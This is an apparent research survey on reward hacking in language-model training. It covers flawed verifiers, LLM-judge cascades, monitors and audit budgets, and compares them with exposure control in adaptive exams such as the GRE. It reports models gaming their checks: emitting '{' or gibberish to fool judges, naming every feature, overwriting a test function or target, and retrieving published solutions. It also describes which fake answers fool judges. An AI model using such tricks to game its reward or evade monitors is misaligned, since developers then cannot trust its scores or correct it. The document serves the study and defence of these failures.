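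The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the check accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right value. Egashira and colleagues removed half of that range, so that the check accepted errors in only one direction. This lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse, probably because training pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate every time.

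### Using the perfect check on some steps

In the same experiments, Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use of a perfect check is enough. They used the perfect check on every tenth or every second training step and the flawed check on the rest. Where the flaw had caused a stall, using the perfect check every tenth step removed most of the harm. In the "python" case, using it every tenth step only slowed the collapse, but using it every second step prevented it.

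The model usually kept the keywords in its answers but learned to combine them with correct reasoning. The flawed check then gave every answer the same reward, so it stopped affecting training, and nearly all of the learning came from the steps with the perfect check.

No single rate of strong checking was enough for every flaw, and a developer who doesn't know which flaw is present can't tell which rate is needed. On the steps that used the perfect check, it scored every answer. Auditing a tenth of the answers on every step could work differently, because unaudited hacks would compete with honest answers in the same group. Later experiments on LeetCode and Countdown-Code tasks examine this.

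### A second check that opened a gap

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to a cascade in training. The first check used rules to compare each mathematical answer with an answer key. More than 99% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it rejected about 14% of correct answers because they were in an unexpected form. An LLM judge therefore rechecked every answer the rules rejected.

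A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when it trained on the cascade with a general-purpose judge of 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 55.0% when it trained on the rules alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on examples of right and wrong verdicts, which made it more accurate on stored answers but a worse source of reward.

After about 450 training iterations, the reward suddenly rose while a reference score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long passages of gibberish. Moya and colleagues describe this divergence between reward and correctness in theory. The best version of the policy from that run scored only 55.6%.

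Huang and colleagues also tested the judges directly, using 13 types of fake answer. The table gives results for two of them, meaningless symbols and opening phrases that tell the judge the answer is correct. The share of right answers recognized is calculated only from right answers that the rules had rejected.

| Second check | Right answers recognized | Fooled by symbols | Fooled by opening phrases | Hacked in training |
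|---|---|---|---|---|
| General judge | 49% | 23.6% | 21.7% | No |
| Same judge, fine-tuned | 62% | 29.5% | 35.0% | Yes |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% | No |

The judge xVerify was hard to fool. It gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a fake answer more opportunity to mislead the judge. Size doesn't seem to explain xVerify's resistance, since a version with 0.5 billion parameters was almost as hard to fool as the larger one, while one type of fake answer fooled a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model 37.8% of the time. During training with the larger xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference score.

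In this cascade, the second check could only add to the accepted answers. The rules alone would have given a bare "{" no reward, but the cascade sent it to a judge that might accept it. Sending rejected answers to another check is safe only if that check is also hard to fool. An audit, by contrast, can only take rewards away.

### A repair with a different check

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks for a user, combines fixed rules with an LLM judge to score agents. When the developers used this scoring as a training reward, an agent working on search tasks learned to put increasingly complex code into its output, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong results. The developers added a check on output style, the same for every task, and found that it prevented further hacking. They give no rates, so the case shows that such a fix can work but not how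 reliably.

Measuring accuracy on stored attempts might not have revealed the problem. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind Gaia2, reports that the combined scoring agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 stored attempts, versus 72% for an LLM judge alone. Those attempts came from various models running the benchmark, not from an agent that had been trained against the judge.

### When the policy is as capable as the judge

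A stronger judge may also have less of an advantage as the policy improves. In an exploratory part of the MBPP study, Zhang asked leading models to read programs that had passed the original tests and rate how likely each was to be correct. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%.

When judging programs from the small trained models, GPT-5.6 scored about 96% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell to 62% on programs it had written itself, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 64% on its own programs. When these two models judged each other's programs, the scores stayed between 59% and 64%, so favoritism towards their own work is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. The mistakes of more capable models may be harder to see.

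The programs differed between these tests, and the comparison covered only two judges. But if the result holds more widely, a cascade that ends in an LLM judge will become less reliable as the policy catches up with that judge. Running more tests or using the program in practice would then be a better last step than having another model read it.

### Measuring a flaw before training

Most experiments can't measure hacking exactly because they have no perfect check. For *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built tasks that do have one. A small program decides whether to allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features each decision depends on. A language model has to explain a decision, and its score on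 the perfect check rises when it names relevant features and falls when it names irrelevant ones.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues used prepared explanations to measure two properties of each flawed check:

- The signed gap is the check's average score minus the average true score. A check with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.
- The selection error is the chance that the check prefers the worse of two explanations. A tie counts as half an error.

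These invented scores show how the two can differ, for a decision that depends on three of the ten features.

| Explanation | True score | Optimistic check | Pessimistic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the three relevant features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Names one relevant feature | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Names all ten features | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The optimistic check has a signed gap of +0.21. It ranks one pair correctly, ties on another and reverses the third, so its selection error is 0.5. The pessimistic check has a larger gap, −0.39, but a selection error of zero. The pessimistic check would be harmless in GRPO, because multiplying every reward in a group by 0.4 leaves the advantages unchanged. With the optimistic check, the model would learn to name every feature.

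Even the pessimistic check could be harmful if a router decided which explanations it scored. Suppose the router sends the best explanation to the pessimistic check, which gives it 0.40, and sends the explanation that names all ten features to the exact check, which gives it 0.46. The worse explanation then gets the higher reward, even though each check ranks explanations correctly by itself. Checks used within a group therefore need to score on the same scale as well as rank explanations correctly.

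### What happened with optimistic checks

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of seven kinds of flawed check, recording the exact score of every answer. The model's exact score started at 0.731.

| What the check rewards | Selection error before training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The exact score, but with some similar features merged | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
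| The exact score, with 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Where there are two scores, they come from two training runs with different seeds.

The check that tested only whether the model named enough features overestimated its score, and the model exploited this by naming almost every feature. By the end of training, it named an average of 7.5 features in one run and 8.6 in the other. In the first of these runs, the model averaged 0.940 on the check, but its exact score was 0.667.

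The check that covered only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage. A flaw can steer training only when rewards differ within a group, and every answer soon earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps had no effect on the model.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarize this with a formula for damage, which is the difference in final exact score between training on the exact check and training on the flawed one:

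$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \times s \times u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error on the training tasks, and $u$ is the share of steps in which the rewards within a group differ. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The formula fits the first set of experiments well, but it was fitted after those experiments finished.

In a second set with different software and models, the check for enough features reduced the exact score in all ten runs, and clearly in seven. But the score fell by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the first set, and the constants were much smaller. The sign of the gap therefore seems useful for predicting which checks are dangerous, but the formula can't predict how much harm they do.

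In one comparison, more preliminary training raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, perhaps because a more competent model finds the hack more easily.

An LLM judge that did well in tests before training caused no visible harm, and the final exact score was 0.865. This was a single run, and the judge had only the narrow task of picking out which features an explanation named.

### Why studies disagree about harmful errors

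Studies disagree on whether training tolerates many checking mistakes or can be ruined by a small flaw, and much of the disagreement comes from the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues, as summarized by Zhang, found that training suffered little from random errors, which a policy can't learn to exploit, in up to 15% of final verdicts.

Researchers also disagree about whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Arunkumar and colleagues cite experiments by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false negatives did more damage on school mathematics problems. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false positives did more damage than systematic false negatives, because their models learned to avoid the false negatives.

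In a theory by Rad and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether right answers pass checks more often than wrong ones. Right answers did pass more often in Zhang's experiment, where wrong programs did not spread. They also passed more often at the start of the "python" experiment, but the difference in pass rates shrank as the keyword spread.

The effect of errors also depends on the training settings. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments with 15% random errors, the final score was 0.678 when the software limited the size of each update and 0.083 when it didn't. Their errors also affected each of ten features separately, so about 80% of answers contained at least one error. Two studies with a 15% error rate can therefore differ greatly in how many answers contain errors.

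### Searching for gaps in advance

A developer can look for learnable errors before training begins. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The share of passing programs that failed the extra tests predicted well where training would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 problems this audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half the failures.

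This suggests a simple form of routing that concentrates strong checks on problems where the cheap checks are known to let bad outputs pass. It should work while the policy keeps making its old mistakes, but any new trick it learns may succeed on problems that looked safe.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) instead uses fuzzing, which tests a program with many unusual inputs. The program tested is the check, and the aim is to find flawed answers that it accepts. For instance, a check might treat printed text as proof that a program works. Fuzzing needs no trained policy, so it can find tricks that the current model never uses.

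Not every trick found this way will matter in training. Symbols fooled Huang and colleagues' general judge in 23.6% of tests, but their policy never learned to exploit this. They suspect the policy wasn't capable enough, in which case a stronger one might succeed against the same judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which known tricks a policy learns to use against a particular judge, so that developers can screen judges before training.

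### Checks that change with the policy

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed check stays effective as a policy becomes more capable. Its main evidence comes from training a model called Qwen-Turbo to repair real software, with tests as the reward. The Qwen Team had already removed some obvious leaks, such as later versions of the code that contained the solution, but the model still retrieved a published solution in 4.3% of attempts. Of those attempts, 72.3% passed, compared with 60.0% of attempts overall.

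The team then added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, network use and edited files, and lowers the reward when it finds a known way of cheating. An AI reviewer periodically examines recent attempts, mainly those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. The team adds recurring new tricks to the monitor's list before training continues.

The results below are for three software repair benchmarks. A flagged pass is an attempt that passed the tests but set off the monitor, and a clean pass is one that passed the tests without setting it off.

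| Benchmark | Training | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Without monitor | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | With monitor | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | Without monitor | 50.7% | 23.8% | 74.5% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | With monitor | 66.3% | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Without monitor | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
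| SWE-Bench Pro | With monitor | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests more often on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen it. But on average, 28.6% of its attempts passed the tests but were flagged, compared with 0.6% for the model trained with the monitor.

These figures probably overstate the improvement. The monitor used in training was also used to judge which passes were clean, so any pass that relied on a trick missing from its list was counted as clean. The comparison also pits a regularly updated monitor against no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed.

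The team saw a similar problem with web pages. A judge that looked at the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the policy learned to write more code. A judge that scored recordings of the page in use avoided this problem without requiring continual updates.

Training against xVerify ended without visible hacking, and Zhang's leaky tests caused no growing problem over 800 steps, so these experiments don't show that every fixed check eventually fails. But the train-listing trick began to spread rapidly only around step 250, and the symbol trick only around iteration 450. A few hundred steps without visible hacking are weak evidence that a check will keep working in a longer run or against a stronger policy.

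### Manipulating the choice of check

Attackers can also target a system's decision about which model should answer a question. *Forced Deferral* (2026) shows this for confidence signals in model cascades, and *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) shows it for cascades more generally. These are deliberate attacks from outside the system. A policy in training would have to discover such a manipulation through its rewards, and it would benefit from avoiding the stronger check. None of the training experiments above gave a policy that opportunity, because none used the policy's confidence to decide which answers to check.

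## How do adaptive exams stop their best questions from leaking?

Adaptive exams limit how often each question appears, even if that sometimes means asking a slightly less informative one. In simulations, this reduces precision only slightly when the pool holds hundreds of similar questions. However, the limits only slow leaks, and they protect poorly against an organized group. A model in training is harder to guard against than such a group because it learns from every score and never needs to see the check. Nobody appears to have tested these limits in model training, so the case for using them there rests on reasoning alone.

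### The GRE in 1994

Many American graduate schools require the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs. In 1994, ETS offered a paper version four times a year, with different questions each time. It also offered an adaptive computer version that reused its questions and was available almost every day. About 100,000 of the year's 420,000 test takers chose the computer version, according to the Deseret News.

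Kaplan, an exam preparation company, had heard from clients that lists of questions were available in advance. It sent about 20 employees to take the computer version of the GRE once each and remember whatever they could. Within a few weeks they had collected 70% to 80% of the questions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan's GRE director said that telling each person to memorize ten particular questions would have been more efficient.

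ETS halted computer testing for the last week of December to introduce procedures that would show each question to a smaller share of test takers. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. In the dispute that followed, described in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995), Kaplan claimed that someone who took the test twice in six months would know half the questions. ETS said its question pools were too large for anyone to cheat by memorization, but it promised more pools and hundreds of new questions.

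ETS and Kaplan settled in January 1998. Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to copy ETS questions again, and puts the number of test takers at 22. The judge found that Kaplan had proved its main point, that some questions reappeared often enough to make cheating possible.

### The leaks of 2002

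In August 2002, ETS announced in *Paper-Based GRE General Test Returning to Parts of Asia* (2002) that websites in Asian languages were offering questions from the live computer version of the GRE. Test takers had memorized the questions and posted them. On a scale from 200 to 800, average scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, while results from more than 40 other countries looked normal, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). ETS went back to paper in China, Taiwan and South Korea, where about 55,000 people a year took the exam.

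The first warnings came from outside the exam, when graduate school deans complained that some applicants' scores didn't match their English. Their complaints helped prompt the investigation. An adviser at the University of Texas told CBS News, in *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, that every year someone arrived from China with a high verbal score and little or no English.

The GRE already had limits on how often questions appeared. Kelly (1999) reports in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* that ETS was using one of the more advanced methods by early 1999. If it still was in 2002, the limits didn't prevent the leak. Such limits reduce what any one person sees, but a website can combine what hundreds of people remember.

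ETS then planned to give a completely new GRE on each of 35 dates a year, instead of reusing questions across more than 250 dates. The Harvard Crimson reported in 2007 that ETS had dropped the plan after four years and $12 million because it couldn't provide enough seats on so few dates.

### Why a few questions do most of the work

The owner of a paper exam can control how often people see its questions by deciding how often to reuse a set and how soon people may retake the test, as Stocking (1993) notes in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm*. An adaptive exam chooses each question separately. In its basic form, the software always picks the question that gives the most information at the test taker's estimated ability. Everyone starts from the same estimate, so everyone gets the same first question. After that, the software keeps picking the questions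 that best separate stronger from weaker test takers.

Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, report a simulation with 360 mathematics questions and 20 questions per test. Without limits on question use, the software never used 61% of the pool, and at least one question was the same for every test taker.

They use two measures of the problem. A question's exposure rate is the share of tests in which it appears. Test overlap is the share of questions that two test takers have in common, averaged over all pairs. If question $i$ has exposure rate $r_i$, the chance that two randomly chosen test takers both got it is about $r_i^2$. Adding this up over the pool gives the expected number of shared questions, and dividing by the test length $k$ gives the overlap:

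$$\text{overlap} \approx \frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{k} = \frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{k}\,S_r^2$$

Here $n$ is the size of the pool and $S_r^2$ is the variance of the exposure rates.

Suppose a pool has 300 questions and each test uses 30. If all 300 appear equally often, each has an exposure rate of 10%. The squared rates add up to 300 × 0.01 = 3, and the overlap is 3/30, or 10%. If only 60 of the questions are ever used, all equally often, each of those has an exposure rate of 50%. The squared rates then add up to 60 × 0.25 = 15, and the overlap is 15/30, or 50%. The average exposure rate over the pool is 10% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how concentrated the exam is.

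Adding questions to the pool does little if the software keeps choosing the same ones. In another simulation that Chen and colleagues report, with 30 questions per test, doubling the pool from 360 to 720 questions reduced the overlap only from 37% to 34%.

### Random choice and the Sympson–Hetter filter

An early remedy, from 1983, added randomness. The software picks the first question at random from the five most informative, the second from the four most informative, and so on. From the fifth question onwards, it always picks the most informative one, so most of the test has no protection.

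James Sympson and Rebecca Hetter proposed a more direct control in 1985. It separates selecting a question from actually asking it:

1. Choose a maximum exposure rate, or cap, and simulate thousands of tests to find how often the software selects each question.
2. Give each question a pass probability. This is 1 if the software selects the question no more often than the cap allows. Otherwise it is the cap divided by the selection rate.
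3. Run the simulation again. Blocked questions give up their places to others, which may now exceed the cap, so repeat the adjustment until the rates settle.
4. In the live exam, draw a random number each time the software selects a question. If the question fails the draw, remove it for this test taker and try the next best.

If the software selects a question for 80% of test takers and the cap is 20%, the pass probability is 0.25. The question is then shown a quarter of the times the software selects it, so it appears on 20% of all tests.

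Chen and colleagues compare these controls for a pool of 360 questions and tests of 30. If all the questions were used equally often, two tests would share an average of 8.3% of their questions.

| Control | Highest exposure rate | Average overlap | Highest overlap between two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37.1% | 100% |
| Random choice for the first few questions | 72.0% | 36.4% | 100% |
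| Sympson–Hetter, cap of 10% | 13.6% | 10.4% | 60% |
| Separate limits by ability | 10.3% | 8.9% | 33% |

The overlap formula explains the third row. A 30-question test with a cap of 10% must use at least 300 questions, and using exactly 300 equally often gives an overlap of 10%. Nothing makes the software spread its choices further, so doubling the pool to 720 left the overlap at 10.3%.

### Limits that depend on ability

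A cap on a question's overall exposure rate can hide heavy use within one group. Kelly cites a simulation in which a very hard question had an overall exposure rate of 20% but was given to almost every high-ability test taker. If strong test takers shared the question with one another, those yet to take the exam would be nearly certain to see it.

*A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Lewis and Stocking, 1995) therefore made the limits conditional on ability. Each question has a separate pass probability for each ability level, and the software uses the one that matches its current estimate for the test taker. In the table above, this cut the highest overlap between two tests from 60% to 33%. It also made a larger pool useful, with average overlap falling to 5.9% when the pool had 720 questions.

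### Updating the limits during the exam

The simulations behind the Sympson–Hetter filter are slow, and the exam's owner has to repeat them whenever the pool changes. Van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, avoid this by setting the limits from live data. Before each test begins, the software draws at random which questions this person may receive. After the test, it updates each question's chance of being eligible for the next person. Barrada, Veldkamp and Olea (2009), in *Multiple Maximum Exposure Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, give a simple form of the update:

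$$E_{\text{next}} = \min\left(1,\; E_{\text{now}} \times \frac{r_{\max}}{r}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the chance that the question is eligible, $r$ is its exposure rate so far and $r_{\max}$ is the cap. If the cap is 25% and half of the test takers have received a question for which all of them were eligible, the next person has a 50% chance of being eligible for it. If the exposure rate later drops to 20%, that chance rises to 62.5%.

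Van der Linden and Veldkamp tested their method in a simulation of the Law School Admission Test with 10,000 test takers. Without limits, 38 questions or reading passages exceeded the cap of 25% of test takers, and on average 70% saw each of them. The method brought all 38 down to the cap, apart from random excesses of less than one percentage point, and the rates were stable after 1,000 test takers. The software can also give old data less weight, so the limits depend mainly on the last 1,000 people.

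### Saving the sharpest questions for later

The basic selection rule uses the sharpest questions early, when the test taker's ability is least certain. They are often wasted there, because a sharp question gives a lot of information only near its own level of difficulty. Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying proposed the reverse order in 1999. *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* (Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, 2006) describes the steps. The designer sorts the pool by sharpness and divides it into layers. The software draws the first questions from the bluntest layer and the last from the sharpest, each time picking the question in that layer whose difficulty is closest to the test taker's estimated ability.

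This spreads use more evenly, but it can go wrong if the sharpest questions are also the hardest, as they often are. The sharp layer then has too few questions suited to weaker test takers, so the exam overuses those few. Grouping questions by difficulty first, then taking one from each group for every layer, fixes this. In simulations by Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, it removed about 74% of the unevenness and slightly improved precision.

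The live limits can follow the same idea. Barrada, Veldkamp and Olea replaced a fixed 25% cap with one that starts near the lowest possible value and reaches 25% only at the end of the test. Every question in a 500-question pool then appeared, whereas about 60% had never appeared under the fixed cap.

### How much precision the limits cost

The rising cap reduced overlap by 40% and increased the typical error by less than 0.01, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. With a working pool of only 197 English grammar questions, it reduced overlap by 27% for the same loss of precision. In the law school simulation, the loss of precision was too small to matter in practice.

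*A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* (Leroux, Lopez and colleagues, 2013) also found similar precision across methods that used very different shares of the question pool. One method used almost every question, while random choice, the Sympson–Hetter filter and unrestricted selection each used about half or less of a large pool.

Limiting how often the best questions are used causes only a small loss, because the next-best question is usually almost as good. In the law school pool, only 38 of 353 questions and passages needed limits. The loss would be larger in a pool with few good substitutes.

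Current exams can set much lower caps. Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, describe a common ceiling for important exams as about 20%, but they set a target of 1% for two kinds of vocabulary question in the Duolingo English Test. In 100,000 simulated sessions, the highest exposure rates were between 1.09% and 1.24%. Their software chooses each question at random, with a probability proportional to:

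$$w_j \times (\text{information}_j)^{\beta}$$

The weight $w_j$ makes overused questions less likely to be chosen, and β sets how strongly the selection favors informative ones. Suppose three questions have equal weights and information of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. With β = 0, each is equally likely to be chosen. The most informative question has a 57% chance with β = 1 and an 88% chance with β = 3.

A low cap on how often each question can appear requires a large pool of questions. If a test includes 18 questions of one kind and each may appear in at most 1% of tests, the pool needs at least 1,800 of that kind. The Duolingo system therefore puts new questions straight into the live exam and gives them little influence on scores until it has estimated how hard they are.

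### Organized theft

Exposure limits work better against chance meetings between friends than against a group that sets out to copy the pool. If $m$ people take the test and remember everything, the chance that at least one of them sees a question with exposure rate $r$ is:

$$1 - (1 - r)^m$$

For a group of 20, about the size of Kaplan's, the figures are:

| Exposure rate | Chance that the group sees the question |
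|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 87.8% |
| 1% | 18.2% |

A cap of 20% therefore offers almost no protection against such a group. Even with a cap of 1%, a larger group of 458 people would have a 99% chance of seeing any given question.

Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared three methods of selecting questions and found that theft could do very severe damage. The damage was worst when thieves took the test soon after a question pool came into use, presumably because more people could then benefit from the stolen questions. The most vulnerable method was choosing the most informative question with a Sympson–Hetter filter. The filter limits how often the most favored questions appear, but the software still prefers the more informative questions in the pool, so thieves and later test takers are likely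 to see the same ones.

### Exploiting the selection rule

Some test takers could raise their scores on an adaptive exam without knowing any questions in advance. If the exam lets people change their answers, they can first answer every question wrong, which makes the software choose easy questions, and then correct all their answers. The statistician Howard Wainer described this strategy in 1993.

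In *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018) simulated 10,000 test takers answering 30 questions each. The first row shows honest test takers, and the other rows show test takers using Wainer's strategy.

| Changes allowed | Correlation with true ability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest test takers) | 0.98 | 0.22 |
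| Any answer, at the end | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Up to five answers, at the end | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Within two blocks of 15 questions | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Within six blocks of five questions | 0.97 | 0.23 |

When test takers could change their answers without restriction, scores rose by 0.13 on average but became much less reliable, with some people gaining a great deal and others losing. Answering at random before revising raised scores by more, 0.21 on average. Grouping questions into small blocks solves most of the problem because test takers must finalize five answers before the software chooses the next five questions.

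In another strategy, test-takers change an answer when the next question is easier, because that means the answer was probably wrong. This raised scores by only 0.05 on average, but the blocks didn't prevent it.

Researchers disagree about how much Wainer's strategy helps. In *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, Gershon and Bergstrom (1995) calculated a gain of at most 0.2 logits, enough to raise the chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to 55%. Strong test takers always lost, because a perfect score on easy questions is weak evidence of high ability. In *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999) found both gains and losses, depending partly on the scoring method. Scoring may also explain the larger effects in the study by Cui and colleagues, who gave every perfect test the top ability of 3.5, however easy its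 questions.

A router for AI outputs has a similar weakness if the model can revise its work after the router has chosen the checks. An agent could submit a short, simple program that the router assigns only a few visible tests, then replace it with something else. As with the blocks, the developer should lock the answer before choosing checks and rerun the routing if the answer changes.

### Learning a check without seeing it

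An exam question leaks when somebody sees it, remembers it and passes it on. ETS can make each of these steps harder. Hiding a check from a policy protects it much less, because the policy can learn from the reward which answers pass.

A language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues uses a check of this kind. The prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the full answer has 12 digits. The check compares only the last pair with the correct answer, so a response that gets that pair right earns full reward even if the other ten digits are wrong. A policy could learn to neglect those ten digits without access to the check's code.

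Training also provides far more practice than an exam. Over 40 steps of 256 rollouts, a check with an exposure rate of 20% would score about 2,050 answers, and one with a rate of 1% would still score about 100. Most people who see an exam question never pass it on, but training uses every rollout's reward to update the same model. ETS could suspend its exam where people were sharing questions, but a developer can't block the equivalent sharing between rollouts, because training depends on it.

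In training, the total number of times a check is used may therefore matter more than the rate. Van der Linden and Veldkamp suggest replacing questions after they have appeared a set number of times. A developer could retire a check in the same way if a replacement is available.

### When rotating checks should help

Exposure limits can also reduce the reward from a hack. Suppose the check in the digit task examined one of the six pairs at random instead of always the last. The average reward would then equal the share of pairs that are right. An answer with the right last pair and random guesses elsewhere would average about 0.38, compared with 1 for a correct answer, so training would favor correct answers.

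This works because the six versions of the check are equally accurate and cost the same to run, and a hack that fools one of them gets no reward from the others. The hack's average reward therefore equals the exposure rate of the check it fools. With a cap of 20%, honest work earns more reward on any task that the model can solve more than 20% of the time. The calculation is the same as for the audit threshold, with the other checks acting as audits of 80% of the answers. As with audits that carry no penalty, no cap can make honest work earn more on tasks that the model can't solve at all.

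### Too few checks, with too much in common

Most developers have only a handful of checks, while an exam has hundreds of questions. If every answer gets one of four checks, a cap on how often each check is used can't be lower than 25%. For the four invented checks priced earlier (two LLM judges at 1 unit each, a test suite at 5 and a human expert at 50), a 25% cap would send a quarter of all answers to the expert. The average cost would be 14.25 units per answer, compared with 1 for always using the same judge. The small loss of precision in exam simulations therefore doesn't show how much a cap would cost here.

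Checks can also share flaws. Knowing the answer to one exam question rarely helps with the next, but a trick that works on one LLM judge may work on several. Nine judges provide fewer than nine separate obstacles when their errors overlap so much that they are worth about two independent votes. Judges that follow the same written criteria also miss the same things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges with a list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the list preferred the answers from before training. The improvements were mostly on criteria about whether something is present, such as completeness. Rotating among judges that use that list would not fix the problem.

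An adaptive exam can compare people who answered different questions because its statistical model accounts for how hard each question is. GRPO doesn't adjust for how strict each check is, so it can't fairly compare rollouts in the same group if some get a strict check and others a lenient one. Using the same randomly chosen check for all rollouts of a prompt would avoid this, but then every rollout in the group with a hack that passes that check would earn full reward.

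Two lessons from exams seem easier to apply. One is to limit how often each check is used separately for each kind of task. A check that scores 20% of all answers might score nearly every answer to hard programming problems, just as strong test takers all received the same hard question. The other is to compare results across checks, as ETS compared results across countries. If the pass rate rises on a heavily used check but not on a rarely used one, the policy may have learned the heavily used check's flaws.

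### Exposure limits in AI research

The closest direct use is in model evaluation. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built an adaptive test called ATLAS from five standard benchmarks. It estimates a model's ability from 30 to 89 questions per benchmark, including 41 of the 5,600 in HellaSwag. After the first question, it chooses each one at random from the five most informative. The average exposure rate was below 12% and the overlap between tests was 13% to 24%, but ATLAS doesn't cap either. The results came from stored answers by more than 3,000 models, so no model could learn from the test.

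*Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) argues that AI evaluation needs exposure control because benchmark questions end up in training data. Models tend to do better on benchmarks released before their training data was collected than on later ones. Limiting the use of questions could help keep models from seeing them in training, but this is a different problem from a model learning a check through reward.

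No published training experiment seems to have capped how often each check scores an answer. The nearest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who replaced a flawed check with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the flawed check less often reduced the harm, but developers rarely have a perfect check to replace it with.

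## How should a limited number of strong checks be spent during training?

Strong checks do the most good on prompts where few answers passed the weaker check, provided that a caught hack receives a lower reward than an honest failure. In two coding experiments, this combination nearly eliminated hacking with audits of a third or less of the accepted answers. Random audits with the same penalty and budget rule let hacking spread. Developers can also use random audits to estimate how a full audit would have trained the model. This reduces hacking too, but in one of the two experiments the noise in the estimate lowered accuracy. All of this evidence comes from small models, and the researchers treated the strong checks' verdicts as correct.

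### What a caught hack should earn

Li and colleagues treat which accepted answers to audit and what reward to give a caught hack as separate decisions. They tested both in two environments with known flaws. In LeetCode, the weak check will run a test function that the answer supplies, so the model can write one that always passes. The strong check is the problem's real test suite. In Countdown-Code, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can cheat by changing the target in its own file to match its expression's result. The strong check compares the expression with the original numbers and target. Training started from models that already hacked in about a quarter of their answers and ran for 40 more steps.

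Let $a$ be the reward for a pass and $b$ the reward for an honest failure. If all of a group's passes are caught hacks, giving them $b$ only cancels the push towards hacking, while giving them $2b - a$ reverses it. This reflected penalty puts a caught hack as far below an honest failure as a pass is above it. In LeetCode, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure that compiles earns 0.5, so a caught hack gets −2.5.

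Suppose a group of 16 contains four hacks and 12 honest failures. Without an audit, each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. If the strong check catches all four hacks and they get the reflected penalty, the advantages become −1.68 for each hack and +0.56 for each failure. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, giving the hacks almost any reward below $b$ has nearly the same effect in such a group. A penalty of only −0.25 also suppressed hacking in the one run that used it.

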